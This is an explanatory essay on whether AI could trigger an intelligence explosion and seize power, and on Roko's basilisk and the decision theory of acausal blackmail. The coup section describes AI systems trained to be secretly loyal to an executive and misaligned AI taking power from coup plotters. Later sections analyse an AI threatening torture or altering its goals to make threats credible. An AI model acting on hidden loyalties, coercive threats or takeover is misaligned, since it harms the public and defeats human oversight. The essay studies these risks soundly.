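These figures fit Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's, but they come from a period when people still direct much of the research. When ability doubles every year, a two-month lead, roughly how long a leading model stays ahead, gives almost no advantage. If automated research made ability double every week, the same lead would make the leader about 400 times as capable as the runner-up, which might then have no realistic chance of catching up.

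The rankings also depend on what companies disclose. A company whose AI became very good at AI research might keep it for itself rather than sell it to competitors, and outsiders would then see a close race between the models on sale.

### Measuring AI's contribution to AI research

Progress could slow down even if AI did all the research, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). New ideas could become harder to find, or the research could need more computing power or data than anyone could supply. An intelligence explosion therefore might not follow once machines can design better machines, although Good wrote that it "unquestionably" would.

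Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. This loop could keep progress accelerating without any increase in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power for training. By one set of estimates, tripling research effort roughly triples the efficiency of the algorithms, which adds about seven points to the Epoch index. To sustain the loop, those seven points must lead to roughly another tripling of research effort, or about 15% more research productivity for each point.

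Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% a point. They started from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude, the company's AI, made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points on the index since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

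The fourfold figure is very likely too high, since people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and this makes the present loop look even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also have no direct measurement of the most important quantity in their model, how much research effort each gain in ability adds.

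In a September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic likewise reported finding no sustained doubling of its research speed due to AI.

METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, published a more worrying assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

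Forecasters also disagree widely. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that one measure of AI progress would speed up threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record at prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, since an AI could build its successor without speeding up progress.

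Even if the loop becomes strong enough, the delay in it still matters, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* emphasizes, because an improvement can't speed up research until someone has built it into a working system. If each round of training and testing takes three months, gains from the loop can't compound every week.

The gains might also be narrow. AI can practise most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI may improve quickly in software and mathematics but slowly at messier work. Such a system could be very good at training its successor and poor at commanding an army or winning over a parliament. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that AI systems seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a complex board game, a weakness that would matter for an AI trying to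 govern an unfamiliar world. Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress, for instance if an AI that excelled at research found a better way for machines to learn.

Would-be rulers also need chips, electricity and buildings, which other people control. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments that expect an intelligence explosion may take over the leading project before it finishes, as Bostrom suggested. That would make it less likely that a single company wins, but it could put an even larger share of the world's AI under one authority.

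### People who seize power with AI

A government or company in that position might not need an AI that wanted to rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use obedient AI systems to take over a country. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could replace these people with systems built to be loyal to him.

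The loyalty could be open, as when a head of state orders military robots to obey only him. Or an executive at an AI company might train its systems to be secretly loyal to him. Those systems might then help build later ones and pass the loyalty on, until even the armed forces relied on AI that he controlled. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents' computers and develop new weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, check their systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

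A coup in one country would not create a singleton unless that country also had a decisive advantage over all others. Even then, the ruler would be a person or group using AI. That would be a disaster for everyone else, but it would not be loss of control as researchers in this field usually define it, or fulfil step 2.

A commenter on the Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar post argued that people who attempt a coup using AI would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems, and they couldn't easily ask others to monitor the systems, because the plan depends on keeping others out. If the systems handed power back to the plotters afterwards, that would be evidence of their obedience, but by then it would be too late to correct a mistake.

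## What Roko's post argued

The ruler in Roko's post is a singleton that has turned out well. Roko wrote the post in July 2010, when he was an intern at the Singularity Institute and a respected, prolific writer on LessWrong. His readers already believed that AI could either end humanity or save it, and some of them gave money to make the good outcome more likely. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours, but copies survive. The post is so full of the forum's jargon that outsiders can hardly follow it, which helps explain why later summaries differ from it so much.

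### The donors' problem

On 22 July, the day before his basilisk post, Roko published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden". Public choice is the branch of economics that studies how people with private interests make collective decisions. Everybody benefits if humanity survives, including people who donated nothing, but a donor's household bears the whole cost of a donation.

According to RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, written by critics of LessWrong, Roko asked in the post how committed donors could give everything they had to the cause without feeling guilty about neglecting the people they loved. Some of the institute's donors faced this difficulty, as their partners had threatened to leave them for giving away too much of the couple's money.

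The next day, Roko introduced the punishing AI in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which was about how to make life easier for people who were already giving.

### An AI that does what people would want

Roko's AI follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the goal Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Suppose a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI acting on his extrapolated volition would give him box B, because he would want that box if he knew more. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do this for humanity as a whole, acting where people's better-informed wishes agreed, which is what "coherent" means here.

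CEV was meant to spare programmers from having to write down the correct morality, but it was only an outline. Yudkowsky described it as obsolete almost as soon as he had written it, although people were still discussing it as a plan in 2010. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, named it as a candidate for the best solution in principle, but warned that such solutions might be very difficult to implement. Since nobody could run CEV to see what it did, Roko was guessing, and he wrote only that this was what it "might do".

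### The donor clause

A benevolent AI would count each day of delay as lost lives, as Yudkowsky had in his early argument for haste. It would also care about the chance that humanity destroys itself first. It would therefore value anything that made people give more to prevent such disasters, and fear of punishment might do that.

Roko therefore raised the "ominous possibility" that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks but gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Precommitting means binding yourself in advance to do something you may not want to do when the time comes. An AI can't bind itself before it exists, so the threat would have to be acausal blackmail.

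Suppose two people each have $20,000 a year to spare. One has never heard of existential risk and spends the money on holidays. The other gives $15,000 to reduce existential risk and spends $5,000 on her children. Under the clause, only the second person has anything to fear, which is strange because she is the one who gave money to reduce the risk.

Roko saw this and accepted it. He expected "fun and plenty" for people who were ignoring the problem and a "living hell" for many of those working on it, "say, the least generous half". That guess doesn't quite fit his clause, which would make almost every donor liable for keeping something back. If the AI punished the less generous half, no fixed sum would make a donor safe, because the amount needed would rise as other people gave more.

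The people in most danger were those who had thought about the argument. A threat can't influence someone who has never imagined it, and Roko supposed that people who had worked through the reasoning were best able to predict what the AI would do. Giving more out of fear wouldn't necessarily help them, because it would show that the threat worked on them and give the AI more reason to make it. Under the clause as written, this escalation ends only when the donor has given everything.

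Roko did not claim to be certain of any of this, and he asked readers to consider it even if they put the probability at only 1%. Some months later he mentioned "1/500 type numbers" for the harm such ideas could do. As evidence that the threat could motivate somebody, he reported that one person at the institute had worried about the punishment so much that they had terrible nightmares. This shows that the idea could frighten one person, but the AI's scheme works only if frightened people give more money, and Roko's report doesn't establish that this person did.

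### The lottery ticket

Roko's way out depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky considered obviously true. According to this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If a lottery's outcome depends on such events, everyone who buys a ticket has a counterpart who wins in some branch.

Roko proposed that donors buy a lottery ticket after firmly committing to give all the winnings to AI research. He thought this would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain, since one version of the donor would become rich and hand over the fortune. The other versions could keep the rest of their pay and go home to their families. He combined this with a plan to trade with unfriendly AIs in other branches, offering them resources in the branches where things went well in return for mercy in those where they did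 not. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, Roko answered "sure".

Buying the ticket is a poor way to donate. If it costs $1 and offers a one in 10 million chance of $5 million, the average gift is 50 cents, half of what the donor would give by donating the dollar directly. Many worlds doesn't change this, because the branches in which the donor wins have only one ten-millionth of the total weight. The trick could still be worthwhile if a huge sum in one place achieved far more than the same money spread thinly, as it might if a project couldn't start without $5 million.

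Even then, the AI would have little reason to spare someone for buying a ticket. The woman in the earlier example gave three-quarters of her spare money and was still liable to punishment.

### Pitchforks

Roko stated his conclusion most clearly in his replies to commenters. One objected that threats of torture would be more likely to send a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring in donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He suggested replacing CEV with a goal that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers", meaning people who work or give money to reduce existential risk.

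Roko therefore wanted to change the AI. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, points out that many people who retell the argument draw the opposite conclusion. They start from the same claim, that if people build this AI it will torture those who didn't help enough, and conclude that everyone should help. That follows only if the AI will be built anyway, because if people can still choose what to build, the claim is a reason to build something else.

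Bensinger somewhat overstates his case when he calls the post the opposite of an attempt to get people to donate. The post offered donors a way to satisfy the AI, and Roko said he was using it. Someone who read the post without the replies could reasonably have taken it as advice on how to live under the threat. Roko's proposed fix was also narrow, since it would stop the AI from threatening people who reduce existential risk but still let it threaten everyone else.

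Yudkowsky agreed with Roko that an AI design should be rejected if it would torture people for not helping. He later wrote that in that case he "would just build a different AI instead". They disagreed about whether CEV was such a design. Yudkowsky put the probability that a friendly AI would punish people this way at about zero, because torture and blackmail go against common human values.

Roko called the punishment unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and a utilitarian AI might torture a thousand donors if the threat saved a million lives. CEV, however, tells an AI to find out what people would want, which may not be the greatest total well-being. If well-informed people would still reject torture as a way of raising money, an AI that followed their wishes wouldn't use it. Roko could reply that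 people who knew more and thought better might become utilitarians. Neither side could settle this without a working version of CEV, but Roko was the one making a specific claim about what humanity would want, and he gave little support for it.

The argument also depends on how the AI makes decisions. An AI that considers only what its acts will cause has no reason to punish anyone for failing to donate years earlier. In the discussion under Bensinger's post, one participant called the blackmail a distraction from a simple complaint, that a utilitarian AI would commit atrocities for the greater good. Another answered that Roko was attacking a combination of utilitarian values and Yudkowsky's kind of decision theory. The second reading fits the post better, because even a ruthless utilitarian AI would probably not punish the donors without that kind of decision theory.

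Roko argued that a threat can't work if nobody has heard of it, so publishing his argument was odd if he believed it. His defenders in the same discussion replied that someone else would eventually think of it, and that AI designers needed to know about the flaw in time to remove it.

### Two earlier posts by Stuart Armstrong

Some of these ideas had already appeared in "The AI in a box boxes you", which Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, published on LessWrong in February 2010. In his story, an AI locked inside a computer asks its guard to release it. It says that if he refuses, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture them. It will give the copies exactly the experiences he has just had, so each of them will believe he is the guard. It then asks him how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

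If there are a million copies and one original, and none of them can tell which he is, the guard might put his chance of being the original at about one in a million. He may then release the AI to protect himself. The AI already exists and is talking to him, so this threat needs no message from the future. But it works only if he believes that the AI has the computing power to carry it out, and that a copy in a computer could feel what he feels.

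In March Armstrong wrote about blackmail again, this time drawing on a talk Yudkowsky had given at a decision theory workshop held by the institute. According to RationalWiki's article, this second post introduced the idea of acausal blackmail as a consequence of Yudkowsky's decision theory, and by July people at the institute were already discussing something like the basilisk among themselves. Roko combined the threat with CEV and charitable giving, and published the idea.

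### The popular version

The version most people hear leaves out the donors and adds the copying of minds. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) repeats a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, in which the basilisk promises not to make a perfect copy of your mind and torture it for billions of subjective years if you work to create it as fast as possible. The blog compares this to a vengeful God casting people into hell. The comparison fits the popular story better than Roko's post, in which the AI isn't angry with anyone and would punish people only to influence what they did beforehand.

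The copies resemble those in Armstrong's February post. RationalWiki describes Roko's AI as simulating people to predict their behaviour and then punishing the simulations, but it also notes that Roko did not use Armstrong's argument that you might be a copy yourself. Roko's passage about the "living hell" concerns "current existential risk reducers" and does not mention copies.

Other retellings change the AI's character or its demands. The Conversation presents a dilemma in which helping the AI guarantees that humans become obsolete and refusing risks eternal punishment. In a Business Insider article that Bensinger quotes, robots kill people who failed to help them improve the world. IFLScience stays closer to Roko's post, quoting the donor clause and explaining that the AI acts in humanity's interests.

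| | Roko's post and replies | Common popular versions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Friendly, guided by humanity's considered wishes | All-powerful and often vengeful |
| People in danger | Potential donors who knew about existential risk | Anyone who has heard of the AI |
| What they must do | Give all their disposable income to reduce existential risk | Help to build the AI, often as fast as possible |
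| Punishment | A "living hell" for many current donors | Torture of a copy, eternal punishment or death |
| Way out | A lottery ticket with the winnings pledged | Obedience |
| Conclusion | Change the AI's goal | Help the AI |

### Whether a good AI would want people to hurry

The demand for speed is the change that matters most for anyone deciding what to do. Roko described an incentive to raise the chances of a "positive singularity", an intelligence explosion that ends well. Making a good outcome come sooner is a different aim, and the two can conflict, for example if a developer skips safety tests to finish first.

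In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom had weighed the harm of delaying space settlement against existential risk. He concluded that a utilitarian who counts future lives should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point. If humanity's descendants could one day settle other star systems, every second of delay means the loss of trillions of lives that people could otherwise have lived. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, while any delay we can affect is a matter of years or decades. If a good future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years.

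An AI that reasoned in this way would care far more about whether it was built safely than about when. The donor clause is fairly consistent with this, since it concerns giving money to reduce existential risk. The popular version is not, because a person who rushed to build an AI and added one percentage point to the risk of extinction would, by this calculation, have done far more harm than a person who had heard of the AI and done nothing. If the AI punished anyone, the person who rushed would be the more obvious target.

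Bostrom recognized that the balance between speed and safety changes for someone who cares only about people who already exist. In 2010 there were about 7 billion of them, so one percentage point of extinction risk was equivalent to 70 million deaths. At 150,000 deaths a day, that many people die in about 470 days. If the AI could prevent all those deaths from its first day, waiting two years to remove one percentage point of risk would lose more existing lives than it saved, but waiting two years to remove five points would save far more than it lost. Even an AI that counted every daily death as a loss would therefore want people to slow down whenever the extra time reduced the risk enough.

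## Whether a threat from a future AI can bind anyone now

By the time an AI can punish anyone, the people it wanted to influence have already given their money or kept it. Steps 3 and 4 of the basilisk claim must both overcome this problem. The AI needs a reason to carry out a punishment that can no longer change anything, and people living earlier must be able to foresee that it would. Roko borrowed his solution from a long dispute in philosophy about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice.

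### Two puzzles about prediction

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, gives the following version. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has already gone, and nothing you do now will change what is in the box.

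According to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), Nozick thought there were two seemingly valid ways to reason about Newcomb's problem. The first is that people who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty, so you should take only the opaque one. The second is that the million is either there or it isn't, and in both cases you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

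On average, people who take one box win 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and people who take both win 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. Because the large prize is a thousand times the small one, people who take one box do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The other puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself. Two psychological twins sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1 million each. If both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. Whatever the other twin does, defecting brings an extra $1,000. But the twins reason in the same way, so they will make the same choice, and they end up far richer if that choice is to cooperate. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another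 form, with the twin in the predictor's place.

In Roko's story, the person living today is the predictor. She guesses what the AI will do and gives or withholds her money accordingly. The AI comes later, when the box is already full or empty. These roles are easy to reverse because we naturally think of the superintelligence as the predictor.

### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theorists choose by what their acts will cause. They take both boxes, because taking the $1,000 doesn't make the million disappear, and they defect against a copy. Evidential decision theorists choose the act they would be most glad to learn they had chosen. They take only the opaque box, because it is probably full if they leave the $1,000 behind, and they cooperate with the copy.

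Evidential reasoning goes wrong when an act is a sign of something bad but does not affect it. The standard example is an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. An evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because it would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though quitting would not make her any healthier.

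A blackmailer can exploit this weakness. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an AI that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends the AI a letter asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't. An evidential AI that gets the letter pays, because paying would mean there was no scandal. The payment doesn't prevent a scandal, and the researcher can collect it in the 99.6% of cases where there was none.

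Functional decision theory is meant to get the million without falling for the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that more than one thing in the world may compute. Their analogy is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if you imagine one correctly showing a different answer, you have to imagine the other showing it too. A functional decision theorist similarly chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed, including in her twin's head and in the predictor's model of her. So she takes one box and cooperates with her twin. In the smoking case she smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute her decision.

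None of this involves signals travelling back in time. Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory and cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory rest on the same idea. Together, these are known as logical decision theories.

Such reasoning also allows people to cooperate without communicating. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a game that the writer Douglas Hofstadter devised for 20 players. A player who answers C gives each of the others $2, and a player who answers D gives herself $5. If everyone answers D, they each get $5, but if everyone answers C, they each get $38. Players who think sufficiently alike therefore have a reason to answer C. People who write about these theories call this kind of exchange acausal trade, and acausal blackmail uses the same connection between minds to extract something. Oesterheld thinks the connection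 has few implications for dealings between people on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about what others will do than our own choices provide.

### Punishing after the fact

Suppose the AI now rules the world and has a list of everyone who knew about it and didn't help. If it follows causal decision theory, it judges punishment by what the punishment would cause. Punishing these people would use up some resources and couldn't bring in more donations, because the time for donating has passed. So the AI leaves them alone. It might still punish people to frighten others into future obedience, but that would be an ordinary threat, and the AI would have no particular reason to single out those who failed to donate decades ago.

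Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk is that an AI carrying out the threat "just expends resources at no gain to itself".

An AI that followed evidential decision theory would also spare people. It already has the records of who helped, so punishing people now would give it no new evidence about what they did. Yudkowsky and Soares show the same reasoning with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, where an evidential decision theorist who can see the million takes both boxes.

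A functional decision theorist who sees the million still leaves the $1,000 behind. She reasons that the predictor worked out her choice in advance, and that if she were the sort of person who took both boxes, the box holding the million would probably be empty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment" and illustrates it with a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he expects her to pay when they arrive. A causal decision theorist would have no reason to pay once she was in town, and the driver can tell, so he leaves her in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so he gives her the lift.

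An AI that keeps promises after it has nothing left to gain from them might carry out threats for the same reason. Step 3 requires either an AI like this or one that enjoys revenge.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | As the AI, once it knows who helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Takes both boxes | Defects | Does not punish |
| Evidential | Takes one box | Cooperates | Does not punish |
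| Functional | Takes one box | Cooperates | Punishes only if the policy pays |

The person under threat doesn't need an unusual decision theory to have a reason to give. A causal decision theorist who believed the AI would punish her for not giving would give, because giving now would cause her to escape punishment later. Some people are therefore wrong to think that only believers in Yudkowsky's decision theory, which unlike causal decision theory gives them a reason to refuse, have anything to fear.

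### When a policy of punishing would pay

The reply that punishment wastes resources holds for an AI that uses causal decision theory. An AI that chooses between whole policies, however, has to weigh that waste against whatever the policy gained. A simple model with invented figures shows how this comparison works.

Say that one person's help is worth *b* to the AI and that punishing one person costs it *k*. If the AI is the sort that would punish, a person helps with probability *p*₁. If it isn't, she helps with probability *p*₀. The punishing AI receives *p*₁*b* from the average person and spends (1 − *p*₁)*k* on punishment. The merciful AI receives *p*₀*b* and spends nothing. The gain from a policy of punishing is the difference:

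(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*b* − (1 − *p*₁)*k*

Let *b* be 1,000 and *k* be 1.

| *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Gain per person from punishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.7 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | About +9.3 |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | About −10.7 |

If the policy doesn't change how many people help, the AI loses 0.7 per person. If it raises the number of helpers by one percentage point, the AI gains about 9.3. With these figures, the policy breaks even once it persuades about seven more people in every 10,000 to help. An AI that rules the world could punish people using almost none of its resources, so the objection that punishment is wasteful doesn't refute the basilisk by itself.

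But Roko's AI was meant to care about people, so *k* would have to include the suffering of those it tortured as well as the electricity it used. If that made *k* as large as *b*, the threat would have to raise the proportion of helpers from 30% to 65% for the policy to break even. Roko could answer that *b* is also enormous for such an AI, since its early arrival might save millions of lives.

The last row of the table shows the case of the mob with pitchforks, which Roko sided with. In this case, the threat drives away more donors than it attracts.

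*p*₁ is the chance that a person helps given that the AI really would punish, not the chance that a frightened person helps. Suppose that out of 10,000 people, 2,900 help for reasons of their own and another 100 help because they read a frightening article. Those 100 would have read the same article and given the same money if the future AI had been merciful. Then 3,000 people help in either case, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both 0.30. The AI gets the 100 extra donations whether or not it punishes anyone, so punishing the other 7,000 would only leave it worse off.

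So the threat depends on whether people's fear tracks what the AI would do, and even weak tracking can be enough. Suppose a tenth of the population would help if and only if they expected punishment, and they guess correctly 50.5% of the time. Then *p*₁ exceeds *p*₀ by 0.1 × (0.505 − 0.495), or 0.001, which is just enough to make the policy worthwhile for the AI. A critic therefore has to show that people's guesses have practically no connection with the AI's decision, not merely that people are bad at predicting superintelligences.

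### Predicting a mind that does not exist

In LessWrong's example of acausal blackmail, Alice knows Bob's program exactly, but nobody knows the program of a future superintelligence. In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they tried. He had been more anxious in his 2010 comment under Roko's post, where he told Roko not to think about blackmailing superintelligences in detail because only that could give them a motive, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to succeed.

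People have a rough sketch of an AI that is extremely clever, perhaps utilitarian, and perhaps follows some logical decision theory. The sketch fits both an AI that would punish people and one that wouldn't. A person working from it will therefore come to the same conclusion whichever AI eventually arrives, so *p*₁ equals *p*₀.

Someone who takes the basilisk seriously can object that we don't always need to know the details of an AI to predict what it will do. I can't predict the moves of a champion chess program, but I can predict that it will usually value its queen above a pawn, because that follows from the rules of chess. Perhaps punishment follows from the rules of rational choice in the same way, and anyone who understands Roko's argument understands the AI well enough to predict that it will punish.

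The argument that a future AI's threat can bind people now is circular, so it doesn't lead to a single answer. The AI has a reason to punish only if people respond to what it would do, and people have a reason to respond only if the AI would punish. It is consistent to suppose that the AI punishes and people give in, but also that people ignore the threat and the AI doesn't punish. Anyone who assumes the first outcome is guessing, because general reasoning about superintelligence doesn't show that it would happen rather than the second.

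People might still guess right slightly more often than not, perhaps because those who write horror stories about AI and those who build it share a culture. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill notes that predictors often rely on cues like this. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, someone could predict your choice from your nationality without modelling your thoughts. He uses this case to object to functional decision theory, which would apparently treat such a prediction as a mere statistical regularity and recommend taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, if people's guesses about an AI come from films and temperament, an AI that follows functional decision theory has no more reason to carry out the basilisk's punishment than one that follows causal decision theory.

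*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* makes the related point that a commitment made without giving anything up is more effective the better the other party can predict. The desert driver can read the traveller's face to judge whether he will keep his promise, but a donor in 2010 had no comparable evidence of what a future AI would do, because it did not yet exist.

An AI's builders are the people best placed to predict what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can foresee with 90% accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them, which is enough to put the AI in a situation like Newcomb's problem. But programmers who could foresee that their AI would torture people could also change it before they switched it on.

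### Bluffing

The AI could also save resources by letting people expect punishment and never carrying it out. Suppose 3,100 people out of 10,000 donate because they expect the AI to punish those who don't. An AI that was bluffing receives the same 3,100 donations as one that meant the threat, without having to punish the other 6,900 people. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, comparing the bluff to persuading someone that you will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and then defecting.

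Fear therefore isn't enough to give the AI a motive to carry out its threat. People would have to be able to tell an AI that would carry it out from one that was bluffing, and give money only to the first. That takes much more knowledge than fear does, and anyone who made the great effort to acquire it would be giving the AI a reason to punish her.

Blackmailers who already exist can sometimes prove that they aren't bluffing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI might publicly change its own goals so that others believed its threats. An AI that hasn't been built can't do this, and by the time it could, it would be too late to influence the donations it wanted. Someone could publish the design of a punishing AI today and promise to build it, but that would be an ordinary threat from a human being.

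### Refusing

Functional decision theory was designed partly to resist blackmail. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that would ruin both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1 million, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and will start the program only if she foresees that he will pay.

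Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer knows they will pay, so she starts the program. A functional decision theorist would refuse even after receiving the blackmail letter, and he never receives one because the blackmailer knows he would refuse.

A functional decision theorist would pay a blackmailer who makes mistakes often enough. Suppose that 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The refuser then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 he would lose by being someone who pays. Once her error rate exceeds 0.1%, it's better to pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which a functional decision theorist would pay, but this looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average.)

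In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to distant superintelligences. He thought the obvious solution was to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". In the model, a person who would never give because of a threat has the same *p*₁ and *p*₀, so the AI can only lose by punishing her. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had proved this formally and said a proof would need a better version of his decision theory. There is still no general proof that logical decision theorists would always resist blackmail, or that they would ever succumb to it.

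One gap in the solution is that the AI might not judge people individually. If 1% of people would give in to a real threat and the rest would ignore it, then in the model's second row, that 1% makes it worthwhile to punish everyone who doesn't help, including people the threat would never have influenced. An AI that knew people well would save effort by sparing those who firmly refuse, but this would give everyone else a reason to refuse firmly too.

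Refusing blackmail doesn't require a new decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Schwarz explains why he recommended against publishing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper in its existing form. He observes that a proud man might rather have his secret exposed than submit. Refusing is then rational for him even under causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know this about him will look for someone else. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* similarly suggests that an AI could give itself a strong dislike of paying blackmailers.

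It also warns that blackmail is hard to define. An AI that hated giving in to blackmail might be unable to bribe one enemy to join it against another. Yudkowsky's rule of accepting every trade and ignoring every threat has the same difficulty, because following it requires telling the two apart. A baker who keeps his bread until you pay leaves you no worse off than if you had never met, while a gangster who burns down your shop leaves you worse off. Torture is clearly a threat, but an AI that cures everyone's diseases except those of people who didn't help to build it is a harder case. Whether that is a threat or the withholding of a reward depends on what the AI would have done for them otherwise.

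### Objections to functional decision theory

Many philosophers think the theory is wrong. Schwarz asks you to imagine that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. You are certain that you will never be in this position again. He thinks you would be insane not to pay. Blackmailers would probably have left you alone if you were known to refuse, but you are already being blackmailed, and it's too late to change that. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

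He also disputes the claim that functional decision theorists do better in life. Among people who have received a blackmail letter, those who pay do better. He gives a case in which the theory makes its followers miserable. Suppose I know that having children would ruin my life, but I am still glad to exist, and my father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, I probably wouldn't exist, so it tells me to have them.

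In MacAskill's main example, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you did. A functional decision theorist takes the left box, reasoning that if she were someone who took it, the predictor would almost certainly have left it empty, and she would have saved $100.

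MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any reasonable theory should respect, which is that when you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the best one. His principle also applies to the AI in Roko's story, which knows who helped and knows that punishing the others would use resources and gain it nothing. If MacAskill is right, a rational AI would not punish them, and step 3 would fail regardless of what people can predict, although someone could still build an irrational AI.

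Another objection is that the theory's meaning is unclear. To work out what to do, a functional decision theorist has to imagine her decision function giving an answer that it doesn't give. This is like asking what the world would be like if 6288 + 1048 weren't 7336. Schwarz says that we have no good models of impossible suppositions like this, and that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that they can't yet say in general which things depend on a decision in the way the theory requires, and call this perhaps its largest open problem. MacAskill concludes that they have offered more of a "promissory note" than a theory.

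The model above has this problem too. Any given AI either would punish people or wouldn't, and if it follows functional decision theory, which of these is true is a mathematical fact. One of the two probabilities, *p*₁ or *p*₀, therefore describes what people would do in an impossible situation. I can make up numbers for an illustration, but nobody knows how to calculate them for a real AI, even in principle.

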